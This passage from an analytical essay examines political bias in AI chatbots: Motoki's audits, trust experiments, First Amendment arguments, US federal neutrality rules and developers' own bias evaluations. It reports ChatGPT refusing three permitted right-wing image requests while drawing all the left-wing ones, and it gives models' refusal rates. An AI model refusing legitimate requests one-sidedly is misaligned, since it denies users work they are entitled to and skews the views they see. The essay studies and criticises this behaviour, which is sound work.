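Competition between chatbots could reduce the effect if their political leanings cancelled out. The Washington Post's test suggests that they currently don't, since even Gab's conservative chatbot often argued only for the left. Gemini gave two-sided answers, which would weaken a shared leaning but not reverse it.

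Motoki's best reply is that the calculation counts only one episode of political use per voter and leaves out everyone who meets the slant in a school essay, a search summary or a news story. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) argues that small nudges, such as presenting facts selectively, can compound into significant influence. That is plausible, but repeated nudges might also stop having any effect after the first few. The experiments above test short conversations, so they can't show which happens over years of ordinary use.

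The calculation also leaves out policymakers. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* notes that Germany's digital minister has described using chatbots for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. In the group's small-scale tests, naming a centre-right politician in the prompt instead of a centre-left one sometimes reversed the model's answer about which policy the evidence best supported. The model was adapting to its audience rather than leaning left. Still, the result makes Motoki's remark about bias shaping "policies" less far-fetched, because a slanted briefing could affect policy by influencing a single reader.

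### What happens to trust

There is now some direct evidence on trust in AI. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed ChatGPT to change the participants' minds truthfully. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party.

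The strongest warning cut persuasion by 28%. People who saw it wrote more and argued back more, and they trusted AI chatbots slightly less afterwards. People do discount a chatbot when they think it is against them, which partly answers the question the honesty experiment left open.

The result supports Motoki's view that hidden bias is more dangerous than visible bias, and it suggests that publicity about bias, including publicity for his own studies, gives people some protection. But the warning lowered trust whether or not ChatGPT was slanted in that conversation, and it made people more resistant to claims that most economists accept. An exaggerated report of bias could therefore cause some of the loss of trust that he and Pinho Neto fear from bias itself.

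## Refused requests, free speech and the call for oversight

In an image test in early 2024, ChatGPT drew every left-wing picture that Motoki and colleagues requested but refused to draw three of the right-wing ones, which were on racial and ethnic equality, racial disparities and the acceptance of transgender people. When the researchers asked why, it replied that such an image could "propagate stereotypes, misinformation, or bias".

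Google's Gemini was criticized for its images at about the same time. According to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, it had produced historically inaccurate pictures of Nazis and America's Founding Fathers, possibly because its training overcorrected for racial bias. Motoki and colleagues argue that ChatGPT's refusals are harder to detect and so potentially more dangerous. They are certainly harder to detect, because anyone could see what was wrong with Gemini's pictures, whereas a user whom ChatGPT refuses would have to send the opposite request to discover that the refusal was one-sided.

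Motoki told Dolan that the group first thought there might be a legitimate reason for the refusals, such as a tendency to produce disturbing images. The researchers later obtained right-wing images on all three themes and saw nothing offensive in them. However, no one else assessed the images, which may differ from what the original requests would have produced.

The finding is also narrower than the publicity for it. In its 2025 press release, the University of East Anglia said that ChatGPT "often declines to engage with mainstream conservative viewpoints". But GPT-4 wrote right-wing essays on all 19 themes, and ChatGPT illustrated the three disputed themes from a "moderate right-wing perspective". The refusals may have occurred because a filter associated the term "right-wing" with extremism when it appeared next to race or gender. That wouldn't excuse them, because "left-wing" had no such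 effect and many ordinary conservatives would accept the label "right-wing".

### The First Amendment and the fairness doctrine

Motoki told Dolan that the refusals led the group to ask "how could that be fair" and to study how the First Amendment applies to the media.

Motoki and colleagues cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who says that a law forbidding AI systems from producing negative statements about the president would be unconstitutional. His reason is that the people who use AI have First Amendment rights, even though the AI has none. The group points out that ChatGPT's developer is blocking content that the government could not ban. They add that blocking only one side's content may fall under the fairness doctrine, a former Federal Communications Commission rule that required broadcasters to cover controversial public issues and give opposing views a fair hearing.

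The argument fails when it moves from a law to a developer. The First Amendment restrains the government, and Sunstein's imaginary law violates it because it is a law. A magazine that rejects a reader's cartoon doesn't violate the reader's constitutional rights, even though Congress could not ban the cartoon.

The group anticipates this objection in a footnote citing the Supreme Court's 1945 ruling against the Associated Press, in which the Court wrote that freedom from government interference "does not sanction repression of that freedom by private interests". But that was an antitrust case. The government sued over rules that let the news agency's members keep competing newspapers out, and the agency claimed that press freedom protected it. The Court held that press freedom does not excuse publishers from antitrust law, but it did not require any publisher to carry opposing views. The ruling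 might help the group's argument if OpenAI and its rivals had agreed among themselves to block conservative images, but the group doesn't allege that.

A more recent Supreme Court ruling, *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), supports the opposite conclusion. It concerned laws in Florida and Texas that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back to lower courts without deciding whether the laws were constitutional. But the majority wrote that choosing and arranging other people's posts in a feed is protected expression, and that a state can't override those choices to get the balance of views it prefers. If the same reasoning applies to chatbots, the First Amendment protects OpenAI's refusals from government interference.

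Courts may not extend it that far. A chatbot composes new text instead of selecting posts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, also asked in a separate opinion whether a company still makes an expressive choice when it leaves the decision to an AI system.

The fairness doctrine is no better a precedent for regulating chatbots. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1969 largely because broadcast frequencies were scarce and the government had to license them, and the Federal Communications Commission abandoned it in 1987. Running a chatbot doesn't require a broadcast frequency. The nearest equivalent to scarcity is market power, and the 2025 paper cites an estimate that ChatGPT had 60% of the market for AI tools. But in 1974 the Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right of reply in newspapers, even though newspapers had market power too.

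The legal argument is therefore wrong about current American law. There is still a moral argument that a company whose product answers questions for much of the public should respect the norms of open debate, even where no court can force it to. Motoki's own statement in the University of East Anglia's release is defensible because he says only that the finding "contributes to debates" about constitutional protections and fairness doctrines.

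### What Motoki wants done

Motoki's practical proposals don't depend on the constitutional argument. He and his colleagues call for "greater transparency and accountability" from developers and regulators, and say action is urgently needed. He also wants ordinary people to be able to run audits. That was the point of "democratising oversight" in 2023, when the University of East Anglia said the group's test could also detect other kinds of bias. In 2025 he told Dolan that the group wanted "to empower society to be able to oversee these tools", and to give regulators and legislators evidence for their decisions.

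Outsiders found the problem with the first study's prompts because they could rerun the test, which shows the value of open audits. But three academics had missed the problem, so a member of the public with a questionnaire could miss a similar one. An outside audit can show that ChatGPT rejects one request and accepts its mirror image, but not whether the cause is a filter, an instruction or something the model picked up in training.

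Finding the cause requires developers to be open about how they trained a model, what instructions they gave it and what they block. Labelling AI-generated content is a separate measure, and according to the 2025 paper it may not be enough. Besides the experiment on honesty, the paper cites a Harvard computer science course in which 69% of students felt confident or very confident that AI output was accurate, despite being warned to think critically about it. Other research cited in the paper suggests that labels make people believe AI-generated text less, and may also reduce their trust in legitimate content. A label can therefore affect some readers too little and others too much. It also doesn't show which way a text leans, whereas published test results could.

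Motoki doesn't say which standard of neutrality a regulator should use, how large a lean it should tolerate, or which body should enforce the limit. GPT-4's general essays didn't lean the same way on every theme, so a regulator would have to decide whether to judge each theme separately, and whether the rightward lean on military supremacy needs correcting too. Researchers can reasonably supply evidence and leave these choices to others, but until someone makes them, "accountability" has no definite meaning, and two regulators could both follow Motoki's advice and reach opposite verdicts on the same chatbot.

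### The US government's neutrality rules

The US government has since written its own neutrality rules. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". That December, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) set out how federal agencies should implement the order. Russell Vought runs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agency spending.

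Under the memo, language models that agencies buy must be ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", which includes acknowledging uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's output, unless the user asks for such judgments or can readily see them.

The exception for visible judgments fits Motoki's view that hidden bias is the greater danger. The word "intentionally" fits his work less well, because his tests measure a model's output, not its developers' intentions. Motoki and colleagues note growing evidence that many biases come from fine-tuning, the later training in which developers adjust a model's behaviour. But developers can bias a model at that stage without meaning to, so a chatbot could do badly on every test the group has devised and still not break the rule against intentional bias.

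The memo goes into more detail about openness than Motoki does. Vought requires agencies to get at least the developer's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and known risks, guides for users, and a way to report biased output. Agencies can also ask what the filters block, what standing instructions the model receives, and how it scored on tests such as pairs of politically opposed prompts. An agency that asked for all this might well learn why a chatbot had refused a request for a picture, but the memo doesn't require anyone to publish the answers, so the public might not find out.

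The memo also lets agencies end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. But it doesn't set a score that a model must reach, so each agency has to judge neutrality for itself. And it has no direct effect on the version of ChatGPT that students and journalists use.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on the new requirements. Standard contract wording took longer. In August, the Taiwanese news report *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (商傳媒, 2026) described objections from a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. The group called the draft rules vague and hard to implement, and wanted them to require only "commercially reasonable" efforts from contractors.

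The General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, issued its contract clause around the end of September. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reported that some earlier commenters on the clause were relieved but still worried about how it would work. In October, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had followed with guidance for its own buyers. Vought's memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

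### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models

The developers have also started to measure political bias themselves. OpenAI published an evaluation in October 2025 that used about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults, including one-sided coverage and refusing a political question without a valid reason. OpenAI reported that unjustified refusals were rare, that GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models, and that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias.

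The last figure is less reassuring than it looks, because most requests to ChatGPT aren't about politics. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones, or 10% if only one in 1,000 were. The evaluation also covered only text, so it could not have detected a refusal to draw a picture. Brookings complains that OpenAI gave outsiders no way to reproduce the evaluation.

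Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) comes closer to what Motoki wants, because the company released its prompts and grading instructions for anyone to use. The test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair are for the same task but from opposing political positions, and a grader checks whether the model helps equally with both. The test would detect the problem Motoki's group found, since a model that refused only the right-wing request in a pair would score lower.

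| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic also found that Llama 4 refused 9% of requests and the two Claude models 3% to 5%, while Grok refused almost none.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own, which could have biased the results. To check this, Anthropic used GPT-5 as a second grader. The two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. This is decent evidence that Claude wasn't simply favouring its own answers, although two models with the same political lean could agree and both be wrong.

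A bigger limitation of this test is that a chatbot can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still lean left when the user doesn't name a side, which is Motoki's main complaint. This may partly explain why GPT-5 did fairly well here, while its successor GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in most of its answers to the Washington Post. A full audit would have to test both situations and include new models as they come out, since newer models have replaced the ones both companies graded in 2025.

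Political pressure may have helped prompt these tests. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicised its neutrality as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". Motoki might reasonably count published tests as progress whatever the motive. A shift by developers towards the current administration's idea of neutrality would be less welcome.

### Who should decide what is neutral?

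Vice President JD Vance illustrated that risk in a speech in Alabama on 1 December 2026. Webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026) reports that he called the creators of virtually every powerful model extremely secular and extremely progressive, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk". He warned that unless they were accountable to the American people, they would "embed their worldview into every search, every chat".

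Vance shares Motoki's concern about hidden filtering on a huge scale, but his example was the sort of single anecdote that Motoki set out to improve on. Vance claimed that Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it couldn't report an intruder's race or gender.

The exception for Musk is a bigger problem. Molloy (2026), in *Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias*, objects that Vance exempted the one person who has been caught pushing his politics into a chatbot's answers. According to Brookings, Musk's chatbot Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation in July 2025. Musk called the answer idiotic, promised to fix it, and the next day released a new version that named low birth rates. An official who cared about neutrality in Motoki's sense, whichever side benefits, would be at least as worried by this as by anything in Claude.

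The executive order has a similar problem. Brookings quotes it as listing "transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism" among ideological biases. American conservatives associate all of these ideas with the left, and they concern race and gender, the subjects on which ChatGPT refused to make right-wing pictures. A developer anxious to keep its federal contracts could respond by making its chatbot less likely to present the left's view. Vought's memo doesn't repeat the list, and its rules are even-handed as written. But because it sets no threshold, officials could easily apply them unevenly, and a later administration could write its own list.

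Leaving the choice to companies isn't obviously better. They are unelected, and Musk's overnight change to Grok shows how easily one owner can alter what a chatbot tells its users. Switching to another chatbot offers limited protection if most lean the same way. Users still have that option, though, while a government rule can apply to every developer at once.

So far, the danger from officials is mostly potential. Brookings tested chatbots in late 2025 and found no evidence that mainstream ones had moved right to suit Washington. In September 2026, Vance was still praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

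A better option than either is for the government to require developers to disclose their tests, filters and refusals, without telling them what a neutral answer is. Independent researchers could then rerun the tests and publish the results. This is close to what Motoki proposes, and after *Moody* it would probably be easier to defend in court than a rule requiring balance.

Users could supply the missing standard. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall, who also ran the Japanese election test, and two co-authors asked people how slanted chatbots' answers seemed. People overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt led many models to give more neutral answers, which more users trusted. Developers could publish such ratings with every new model, broken down by the raters' politics. Officials could then compare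 chatbots without deciding for themselves what counts as a neutral answer on race or gender.
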